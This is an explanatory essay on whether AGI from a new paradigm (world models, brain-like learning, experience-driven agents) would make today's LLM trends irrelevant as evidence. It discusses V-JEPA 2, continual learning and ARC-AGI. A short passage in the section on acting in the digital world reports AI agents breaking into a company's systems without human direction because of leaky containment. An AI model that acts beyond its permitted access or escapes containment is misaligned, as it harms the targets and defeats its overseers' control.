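# Would a New AI Paradigm Make Today's AI Trends Irrelevant as Evidence?

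## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive and what it will be like rely heavily on trends in today's AI: how much computing power goes into the leading systems, how efficiently they use it, and how hard a task they can finish. Almost all of those systems are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks (software loosely modelled on networks of brain cells) that learn by predicting text and then, usually, from rewards.

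Several well-known researchers think LLMs are the wrong starting point for general AI and expect it to come from a different paradigm, meaning a different basic approach to building AI. Some people conclude that today's AI trends are therefore worthless as evidence about general AI.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the objection is short:

1. AGI will come from another paradigm, and LLMs will not become AGI.
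2. Researchers measure today's AI trends on LLMs.
3. Therefore the trends are no evidence about when AGI will arrive, what it will be able to do or how safe it will be.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI built on learning algorithms like the brain's, comes close to making the objection in this bare form in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the next paradigm to be a very different learning algorithm, so he calls the familiar curves of performance against computing power "just irrelevant" and writes that "all bets are off" after the change.

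Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if evidence about one kind of AI has no bearing on another kind, and few people would defend that as a general rule. Even if AGI comes from a different paradigm, it will still run on chips. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), computing power has become steadily cheaper for six decades. That trend began long before LLMs, which have existed for less than a decade.

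Byrnes supports the assumption with a 2020 paper on scaling, which found different scaling curves for transformers, the design inside LLMs, and LSTMs, an older type of language network. That is fair evidence that exact numbers do not transfer from one design to another. It is much weaker evidence that trends are "irrelevant", since somebody who knew only the LSTM curve would probably still have guessed the transformer curve better than somebody who knew neither. The question for each trend is whether it carries over, meaning that learning it should still change one's expectations about AI of another paradigm. A trend might carry over for timing but not for safety, or carry over only weakly.

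Conversely, LLMs could grow into AGI and the trends could still mislead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction. It notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and that nobody knows exactly how test scores relate to general intelligence. So the objection's premise and its inference need to be judged separately.

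Premise 1 also depends on what AGI means. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Byrnes means an AI that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. An LLM could conceivably meet the first standard but not the second, so two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about premise 1.

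### Two opposite morals

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, describes people who reassure themselves that LLMs can never be AGI, so AGI is too far off to worry about. Byrnes accepts the same premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects a far more powerful kind of AI to emerge suddenly, using little computing power, in a world that has made no preparations.

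The objection alone does not show that human-level AI is far off or that it will arrive without warning. If the trends are no evidence, they are no evidence for a distant date either, so a forecaster who discards them should become less certain in both directions. To conclude that human-level AI is far off, one must also claim that people will take a long time to find and develop the new paradigm, while to conclude that it will arrive without warning, one must claim that the new paradigm would need little computing power and little extra research to reach full strength. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and probably the most prominent believer in premise 1, does not confidently conclude that human-level AI is far off. Sarma and colleagues quote him from 2024 as saying that it "will take several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

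### What an LLM is and how it learns

Developers start with a transformer, a neural-network design introduced in 2017 that relates each piece of a text to the other pieces. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes a huge body of mostly human-written text and repeatedly predicts the next piece. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference between the predictions and the actual text. People don't need to label the text, because the correct answer is the piece that actually comes next.

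Developers then fine-tune the model in several rounds. They show it examples of instructions and good responses, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. After fine-tuning, the parameters usually stay fixed, so the model does not keep learning from its work as an employee would. Developers can still improve its performance by letting it reason at length in writing before it answers (its "chain of thought"), look things up or operate other software.

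Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reward tasks and carefully chosen data, have begun to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. "It only predicts text" therefore describes a 2026 model less accurately than a 2020 one, and a critic who rests premise 1 on that phrase has to say which model they mean. The term "LLM lineage" covers today's models and any successors that developers make by extending them, for example with memory or more reward-based training.

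### Three kinds of trend

The first kind concerns inputs. Researchers track the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, and the money companies spend on chips and data centres.

A second kind concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is measured by how much computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when they find better methods. Multiplying computing power by these gains gives effective compute, a single figure that combines the two. Genewein and colleagues illustrate efficiency with the falling amount of computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. AlexNet was not an LLM, so premise 2 is not strictly true of every trend that forecasters use.

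The third kind, measured ability, is where the objection has most force, and two measures matter here.

One is the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. There is also an 80% version. To build the measure, researchers for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) first timed people with relevant expertise on a mixture of existing tests and 66 new short tasks. A two-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

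The tasks are mostly software and research work, and the figure can be very different for other kinds of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. It estimated a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, making coffee in the real world. Even someone who rejects premise 1 should therefore hesitate to treat the headline figure as a measure of progress across everything people do.

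The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. It estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, using a statistical method similar to those examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. A model rates higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated harder if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI can therefore compare models that never took the same test, and follow progress after older tests have become too easy to separate the best systems.

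Neither measure depends on how a system works internally, so a system of a wholly different design could get a time horizon and an ECI score if it could attempt the tasks. A new paradigm might therefore break the trend but leave the measures usable. However, a system that learned from video or from moving a robot, and could not yet handle text or code, might improve for years without its progress showing up on either measure.

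### What "paradigm" means

This use of the word "paradigm" comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in his account gives scientists in ordinary periods their puzzles and the means of solving them. Revolutions, or paradigm shifts, interrupt these periods. Kuhn used the word loosely, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him separates three senses. The broadest, which he later renamed the "disciplinary matrix", is the network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work.

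AI researchers use "paradigm" more modestly than Kuhn did, to mean a shared approach to what kind of model to build, how it learns and what it learns from. Two paradigms in this sense can share chips, software, engineers and much of their mathematics. The objection is appealing partly because people hear the AI sense of the word and think of Kuhn's scientific revolutions.

The looser sense doesn't specify how much has to change before a recipe counts as new. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish evolutions from shifts. Evolutions are additions that large research communities are already working on, such as much longer memory, learning that continues during use, and training to make decisions in interactive settings. Shifts are more drastic changes, such as completely new network designs or new procedures for adjusting the parameters, and the group thinks they are nearly impossible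 to predict.

This line matters a great deal for premise 1. The DeepMind report describes a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, and expects some evolutions to be necessary. But Sarma and colleagues call the sufficiency of scaling existing designs "arguably the central disagreement" in AGI forecasting. The two statements are easier to reconcile if adding to existing designs is distinguished from replacing them. Many researchers think today's recipe needs additions, but far fewer think it needs replacing, and only the latter view supports premise 1. The line is still blurry. The DeepMind report treats world models, which are internal models that predict how an environment will change, both as a direction for evolving current systems and, in explicit form, as a possible shift.

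### How far back the branches part

To put a scale on this, Alexander arranges the main discoveries behind LLMs as a family tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and LLMs would be. The dates and steps below are his, but the last column is an inference from them.

| Date | Step | What AI branching off after this step would share with today's LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections |
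| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of units | The layered structure as well |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning, with many layers, large datasets and fast chips | Much of the training method and hardware |
| 2017 | Transformer, and with it the LLM | The network design and learning by text prediction |
| 2022 | Chatbots, with training on human ratings | The ways of turning a text predictor into an assistant |
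| 2024 | Chain of thought, with more computing power per answer | Nearly everything |

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. As he reads LeCun, the field went wrong at the transformer, so LeCun still accepts deep learning. He expects Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, to want deep learning combined with something else. If he is right, even the best-known sceptics depart from the current approach only at a fairly late step.

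Byrnes uses the same fact about the brain to argue the opposite. He thinks the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, and that it therefore proves a powerful algorithm remains to be discovered. He disputes the word "just" in the reply that this would be just another kind of machine learning. He and Alexander disagree less about whether AGI will resemble a brain than about how much today's deep learning already resembles one.

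The later AGI's development branches off from that of LLMs, the more of today's evidence still applies. If the split comes after 2024, nearly every trend carries over. If it comes after 2010, the hardware trends should still apply, and perhaps the general tendency of AI to improve with scale should too, but the time horizon's growth rate becomes doubtful. If it comes before neural networks, little would carry over except the price and supply of chips.

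The tree is a rough guide, though. A late branching can still disturb a trend. The researchers who introduced the time horizon thought its growth might have sped up since 2024, the year Alexander gives for chain of thought, but the matching dates don't prove that one caused the other. A new system could also include an LLM as a component, which a tree can't show if its branches only divide.

### The main camps

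- Scaling maximalists, as Sarma and colleagues name them, expect more computing power and modest improvements to carry the current recipe to AGI, perhaps by the late 2020s. Their example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.
- Those who expect evolutions think LLMs need additions such as continual learning, and that researchers can build these onto the existing systems.
- LeCun wants to replace LLMs and keep deep learning. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.
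- François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for tests of general intelligence, regards LLMs as a dead end. In a podcast remark that Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls, he said OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years.
- Marcus doubts that deep learning can get there without help from other methods, such as reasoning with explicit symbols.
- Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to displace LLMs abruptly.
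- Economic sceptics, the third group in the RAND report, argue mainly about how fast AGI would change the economy. They can take either side on premise 1.

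## Finding out what would replace language models

People who make the objection often say little about what would replace LLMs. This matters because much of today's evidence would still apply to a successor that kept today's chips, neural networks and reward training. Three proposals have prominent advocates and fairly specific designs: world models (LeCun), brain-like AGI (Byrnes), and agents that learn from their own experience (Richard Sutton and David Silver). Chollet favours another, using deep learning to guide a search through short programs, which is closely tied to his ARC-AGI puzzles.

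### World models

LeCun thinks LLMs did well at language because language is the easy part. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car is fully self-driving, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he explained that predicting the next word works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most information in the real world is far less predictable. He also said that any system that acts in the physical or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions.

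He had put the point more strongly in February, when he told the India AI Impact Summit that LLMs cannot predict consequences and that researchers should abandon "generative approaches" for understanding the real world, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. A generative model produces the thing it predicts, such as a word or a video frame. This works for language because an LLM chooses from a fixed vocabulary and can give every possible next piece of text a probability. But a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network trained to produce the frame closest to the truth on average tends to blend the possibilities into a blur, and it devotes much of its capacity to details that are unpredictable and unimportant, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

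LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the scene instead of the scene itself. The best-documented large example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built at Meta with LeCun on the team. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns a video clip into lists of numbers, one list for each small patch of the clip. These lists are the clip's representation.
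2. The training program hides parts of the clip. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden parts from the representation of the visible parts.
3. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm. It takes the current representation, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the representation of the next frame.
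4. To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal and searches for the movement whose predicted result lies closest to it.

In symbols, step 2 minimises the distance ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖, where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the hidden material, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. It supplies the targets, and the training program does not adjust it directly to make the prediction easier. This is meant to prevent collapse, a failure in which the encoder gives the same output for every video, so the predictor is always right but the networks have learned nothing.

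In step 4, the planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, keeps those that come nearest the goal, and samples again around them. It does this for ten rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan on a single graphics card.

Step 2 used more than a million hours of internet video, but step 3 needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Assran and colleagues then tested the action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, without collecting any data there. For comparison they fine-tuned Octo, a model that learns to copy demonstrated movements, on the larger set of recordings from which those 62 hours came. They gave each system ten attempts per task in each laboratory. These are the average success rates:

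| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With so few attempts, a five-point gap is not meaningful, but a gap between 80% and 15% is hard to explain by chance. The arm succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing it includes grasping it, so the individual figures may be unreliable.

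The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning took four minutes per movement, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task. This is decent support for LeCun's narrower claim that predicting summaries is a better basis for planning than predicting pixels, at least with the models available at the time.

The experiments are a long way from general intelligence, though. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, so the system never had to work out that it must grip a cup before moving it. They also tried camera positions by hand until one worked. They say planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. *Vision-Predictor-Action (2026)* adds that the system has to repeat its search every time it acts.

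Later work addresses these weaknesses one at a time. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, simplified the training to two goals: predict the next representation, and keep the representations spread out in a bell-curve pattern so that they cannot collapse. The model has only 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics card in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained ones. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a policy alongside the world model, so that planning can start from the actions the policy proposes. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues proposed a hierarchy of JEPAs in which the upper levels predict further ahead and set sub-goals for the lower ones.

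A more basic weakness is that a JEPA of this kind predicts one outcome, roughly the average of what might happen. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a preprint by LeCun and two others that offers a partial remedy. Suppose a boat steers left and a hidden current carries it two metres further than the model predicted. To estimate where the boat would have landed by steering right, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right. Some versions represent several possible futures, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that researchers have verified one such design only in theory and on toy problems.

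heise online's *World model instead of LLM* reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised 890 million euros when it had about twelve employees. The company has a short record, and the strongest published results so far come from Meta and from university groups.

#### Testing the data comparison

LeCun often supports his case by comparing how much data language models and children take in. In the version that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports, a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text, each roughly a word) at about three bytes each, while a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 MB a second through the optic nerves. He puts both totals at around 100 TB and concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

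- Text: 20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 TB, or 90 TB for 30 trillion tokens.
- Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB = 115 TB.

The child is ahead by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, so "about the same" is fair. The 2 MB figure is reasonable too. Koch, McLean and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or a little over 1 MB.

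If the two amounts of data are roughly equal, a shortage of data can't explain why the child understands the physical world better. The explanation has to be the kind of data or the way the child learns from it. V-JEPA 2 is awkward for LeCun because it trained on a million hours of video, more than sixty times the waking hours of a four-year-old, and still needed help to move a cup. Its defenders can answer that children also act on the world and see what happens, whereas internet video only shows other people acting. That is a good answer, but it is an argument about interaction, not the amount of data.

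A second problem is that blind children receive almost nothing through the optic nerve and still grow up with general intelligence. This shows that the particular 115 TB in the calculation is not essential. Intelligence might still need physical experience, since blind children do have touch, hearing and a body.

The conclusion is also narrower than LeCun's audience might think. It concerns training on text alone, and developers already train leading LLMs on images and with rewards. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model and tested the combination on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. It scored 84.0, the best result among models of its size. World models could therefore become part of LLMs as easily as they could replace them. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which LeCun asks for systems with world models learned from the senses,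 lasting memory, planning, reasoning, and safety by design. LLM developers are working on adding most of these to their models.

#### Acting in the digital world

LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions is weakest for actions on computers. In an October interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July without human direction. He blamed "leaky" containment and said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. Even if he is right, breaking into a company's systems takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent that could not predict the consequences of its actions at all would be unlikely to manage it.

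He could reply that code is the kind of predictable material LLMs handle best. But then his argument is about the physical world, and its importance depends on the definition of AGI. METR's two-minute estimate for making coffee supports him on robots. If AGI means doing the work people do at a computer, his argument leaves open the possibility that LLMs could do much of it.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes starts from the human brain, the one system that everybody agrees is generally intelligent. Its folded outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which begins in a random state and learns vision, language or engineering from experience. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors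 split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their brains had evolved for.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a general-purpose cortex. In a study published in 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to respond to light through that pathway, but saw less sharply than normal ferrets. This loss suggests that cortical regions have some built-in specialisation, so "one algorithm" is probably an approximation.

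A learning algorithm needs a goal. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, about 96% of the brain by volume in his estimate, includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people.

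In rough outline, the cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to walk to the kitchen, and other learned circuits estimate how well it will turn out. The steering part then supplies the actual reward or penalty, which the brain uses to correct its estimates for next time. Computer scientists call this model-based reinforcement learning. The system learns how the world works, uses that knowledge to consider plans, and adjusts them according to reward. The approach has existed in AI for decades, but Byrnes thinks nobody has the cortex's particular way of learning the model.

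He illustrates the difference with a person remotely controlling an unfamiliar robot. The person improves within hours, without anyone running a research project first. He expects a single AGI design to learn new jobs in the same way, without humans or other AIs building a training course for each one.

#### Why Byrnes expects imitation to run out

Pretraining teaches an LLM to predict what a person would write next, and the finished model then writes its prediction. Brains do not turn observation into behaviour so directly. Someone who lives beside a noisy neighbour learns to expect shouting but does not start shouting too. Byrnes thinks LLMs' shortcut from prediction to behaviour explains both why they gained so much human skill so quickly and why they will eventually hit a limit, since he sees no clear way for it to take them far beyond what people have already written down.

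He imagines a model trained from scratch on data without a single grammatical sentence. He says it would never produce grammatical language, whereas humans invented language, and then mathematics and science, without anyone to copy.

This supports premise 1 but doesn't prove it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he believes LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, but that he won't argue for it there and the world will probably find out soon. His existence proof shows that some algorithm can do everything a brain does, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't.

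No software yet works like the cortex. Byrnes himself writes that theories of the cortex contradict one another and that the simulations based on them are toys with no practical use. One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also notes that simple ideas can take a long time to find, as Judea Pearl's account of cause and effect did. These examples show that late discoveries happen, but they provide little evidence about whether one is due in AI.

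#### The replies

One reply is that researchers have already found much of the algorithm. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, thinks machine learning has uncovered much of how the cortex works. The cortex and a transformer both seem to build large predictive models of their input. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the internal activity of the best transformers predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. But Feghhi and colleagues argued in 2024 that simple properties, such as a word's position and the length of the sentence, account for much of the match, so the similarity is suggestive but not settled.

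If the resemblance is real, the large difference between people and LLMs may lie outside the cortex, in the drives and the machinery for learning from reward. Developers might then reach AGI by adding those parts to an LLM. That AGI would extend the LLM lineage, which would undermine premise 1.

Another reply, which some people draw from work on alternatives to the transformer, is that scale matters more than the algorithm. Several of these alternatives, such as Mamba and RWKV, roughly match transformers without clearly beating them. This is a weak answer to Byrnes, because all these networks learn by the same method from the same text, and something they share could be what limits them.

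The most direct reply to the imitation argument is that LLMs no longer only imitate. With reward training, a model can try many approaches to a mathematical proof and learn from the ones that a program verifies, including approaches that nobody has written down. A 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel is an answer to Byrnes's thought experiment. They trained small simulated agents, with no human language, to cooperate on tasks, and the agents developed a shared code in which they combined symbols systematically. The code was far simpler than a human language, but the agents developed it through reward, with nobody to copy.

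Byrnes can reply that automatic checking works in mathematics and programming but not in most jobs. No program can quickly confirm that someone has run a restaurant well. He expects LLM developers to respond by collecting the emails of successful restaurateurs or building a simulated restaurant, which no human owner ever needed. The disagreement therefore depends on whether skills that LLMs gain from checkable rewards spread to work without such checks, which can be observed. If they do spread, the imitation ceiling does little to limit LLMs.

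### Learning from experience

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that AI has relied too heavily on human data and that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding.

Silver and Sutton also have a deeper objection, which would apply even if the supply of human data were endless. When a model is trained on human ratings, the raters usually judge a plan before anyone tries it. A plan that would work but looks wrong to them gets a low score, and the model learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained on the opinions of experts from thousands of years ago, who might have explained physical events through spirits. It would have learned to reason as they did. They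 argue that a system has to test its ideas against the world to escape its teachers' errors.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton added that LLMs have no real goal. He said they learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and get no correction from the world in normal use. He called pretraining a poor foundation. Patel suggested that a model could begin with human knowledge and then learn from experience. Sutton doubted this would work, saying that AI researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck there, and more general methods overtake them. He had made that historical argument in his well-known 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Supporters of LLMs also like to cite the essay, because in it he praises methods that exploit ever more computing power.

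#### The agent Sutton proposes

Sutton's agent has four main parts. Perception turns incoming signals into a description of the current situation. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how much reward will follow, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. All four keep learning for as long as the agent runs.

At a 2025 conference he outlined a fuller version called OaK, for "options and knowledge", which describes how such an agent could build up abstract ideas by itself. An option is a routine together with a rule for when to stop. The agent repeats a cycle with five steps, which are easier to follow with an example, here a cleaning robot:

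1. It finds a feature of its situation that seems useful, such as being near the charging dock.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it runs the option, including how long it takes and what it costs.
5. It plans with the option as a single step, and no longer has to think through every turn of its wheels.

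The agent then builds new features from earlier ones, which let it plan in larger steps. In the outline, every adjustable value has its own learning speed, which the agent also tunes as it goes. Much of OaK is still a plan, and it relies on neural networks that can keep learning indefinitely, which ordinary deep learning does not provide.

The general idea has some impressive results behind it. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The essay's more recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. Silver has since left DeepMind to found his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

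Both examples come from settings with exact rules and instant, reliable feedback. A Go program can play millions of games in a few days. For the real world, the essay suggests rewards based on measurements, such as heart rate and sleep for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. Those signals arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the agent's advice, so the agent would learn far less from each one.

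AlphaProof is also evidence for the other side. It began with human material and then learned from experience. Patel suggested this combination, and today's reasoning LLMs are trained in broadly the same way. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, answered Sutton in October 2025 by pointing out that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already supplied much of that ability, and pretraining on text may be a crude substitute for evolution. If he is right, Sutton and Silver's proposal is closer to the next stage of LLM training than to an alternative to it.

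#### Continual learning

All three proposals assume that an intelligent system goes on learning while it works, and people who doubt LLMs often say they lack this ability. Today's models mostly can't do it, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, then sending them away and giving written notes on their mistakes to the next beginner, which wouldn't teach anyone to play well, however good the notes.

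There are two technical obstacles. A network that trains on new material can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also lose its ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, measured the second problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the two-thousandth, roughly what a network with no hidden layers achieves.

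They also found that resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units at each step preserves its ability to learn. This is good evidence that standard training has a defect, but the fix was a modest change to the usual algorithm. They tested it on networks much smaller than an LLM, so we don't know whether it would work at the scale of a leading model.

Developers work around models' inability to learn on the job by giving them long working memories and files for notes, and by releasing newly trained versions every few months. Opinions differ on how well these substitutes work. The time horizon METR measures has kept rising, so the lack of true continual learning has not yet stopped progress on self-contained tasks. But METR has models start each task fresh, so its measure cannot show whether a model would improve over six months in the same job, as an employee would.

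Continual learning does not obviously require a new paradigm, and the DeepMind report counts it as an evolution rather than a shift. So someone who believes only that LLMs lack continual learning has a reason to doubt that today's models are AGI, but not yet a reason to accept premise 1.

### What each proposal would keep

The proposals differ from current practice mainly in their data. Each would stop using human text as the foundation but would still run on today's kind of chips. In his family tree, Alexander places LeCun's departure from current practice at the transformer, but the encoder and the predictors in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. V-JEPA 2 also improved with scale, as today's models do. Its average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by 4 points, to 88.2%, through expanding the dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos, tripling the size of the encoder, training for longer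 and using longer, sharper clips.

The entries for brain-like AGI are the least certain, because nobody has built a version of it to inspect.

| From today's AI | World models | Brain-like AGI | Learning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Kept; small versions train on one graphics card | Kept, though Byrnes expects to need very few | Kept, with more computing power going to simulation and to learning during use |
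| Deep learning | Kept, including transformers | Partly: networks of simple units, with an unknown learning rule | Kept, with changes so that networks can go on learning |
| Training data | Mostly video and other sensor data in place of text | The system's own experience; it could read human text but would not learn by imitating it | Data that the agent generates by acting |
| Reward training | Small role; V-JEPA 2-AC used none and searched for a route to a goal image | Central, with rewards from built-in drives | Central, with rewards from measurable results in the world |
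| Test methods | New tests on robots and video; text benchmarks apply only after joining a language model | Existing tests would work on a finished system, but there is little to test before then | Games, simulators and tasks with measurable results; one-off tests miss improvement over time |

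## Checking the claim against abstraction and reasoning puzzles

Chollet's work is the best-documented test of the objection. He built puzzles that he publicly predicted LLMs would fail, then tracked the results. His series, ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), now has three versions. Systems built on LLMs score above 90% on all of them, though on the newest they do so in only one of the two official set-ups. The debate is now about whether those systems still count as LLMs.

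### Intelligence as efficient learning

In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system that masters a task scores

GD ÷ (P + E)

where GD is the generalisation difficulty (roughly, how much of the solution the system could not have taken from its training), P is the knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed. The average over many tasks is its intelligence. An LLM that has processed trillions of words can therefore be very skilled without being very intelligent.

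Nobody knows how to compute these quantities for an LLM, so the puzzles approximate them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format of the early generations. The solver sees two to six examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to remove everything except the largest shape, and another might be to let objects fall. With numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell, a tiny puzzle of the falling kind could look like this:

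```
   Example A            Example B         New grid
before   after       before   after       before
0 3 0    0 0 0       7 0 0    0 0 0       0 6 0
0 0 5    0 0 0       0 0 0    7 0 0       0 0 0
0 0 0    0 3 5       2 0 4    2 0 4       1 8 0
```

Example A on its own fits the rule "move every square to the bottom row". Example B rules that out, because the 7 lands on top of the 2. In the new grid, the 6 should therefore drop one row and land on the 8.

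Each puzzle has its own rule, which uses only ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as counting and movement. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) gives a median time of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

The format limits what a solver can learn from the puzzle itself, but not what it learned beforehand. A company could train a model on a million home-made puzzles, and nobody could tell from the score. The organisers keep some puzzles unpublished, which stops models from memorising the answers, but companies can still train them on similar puzzles.

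### What Chollet expected of LLMs

In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored about 5% on the puzzles. In an interview with Patel that month, Chollet described an LLM as a kind of memory that stores a vast number of patterns and blends them to answer questions, which works when a question resembles something in the training data but fails when it is really new. He called LLMs an off-ramp on the way to AGI.

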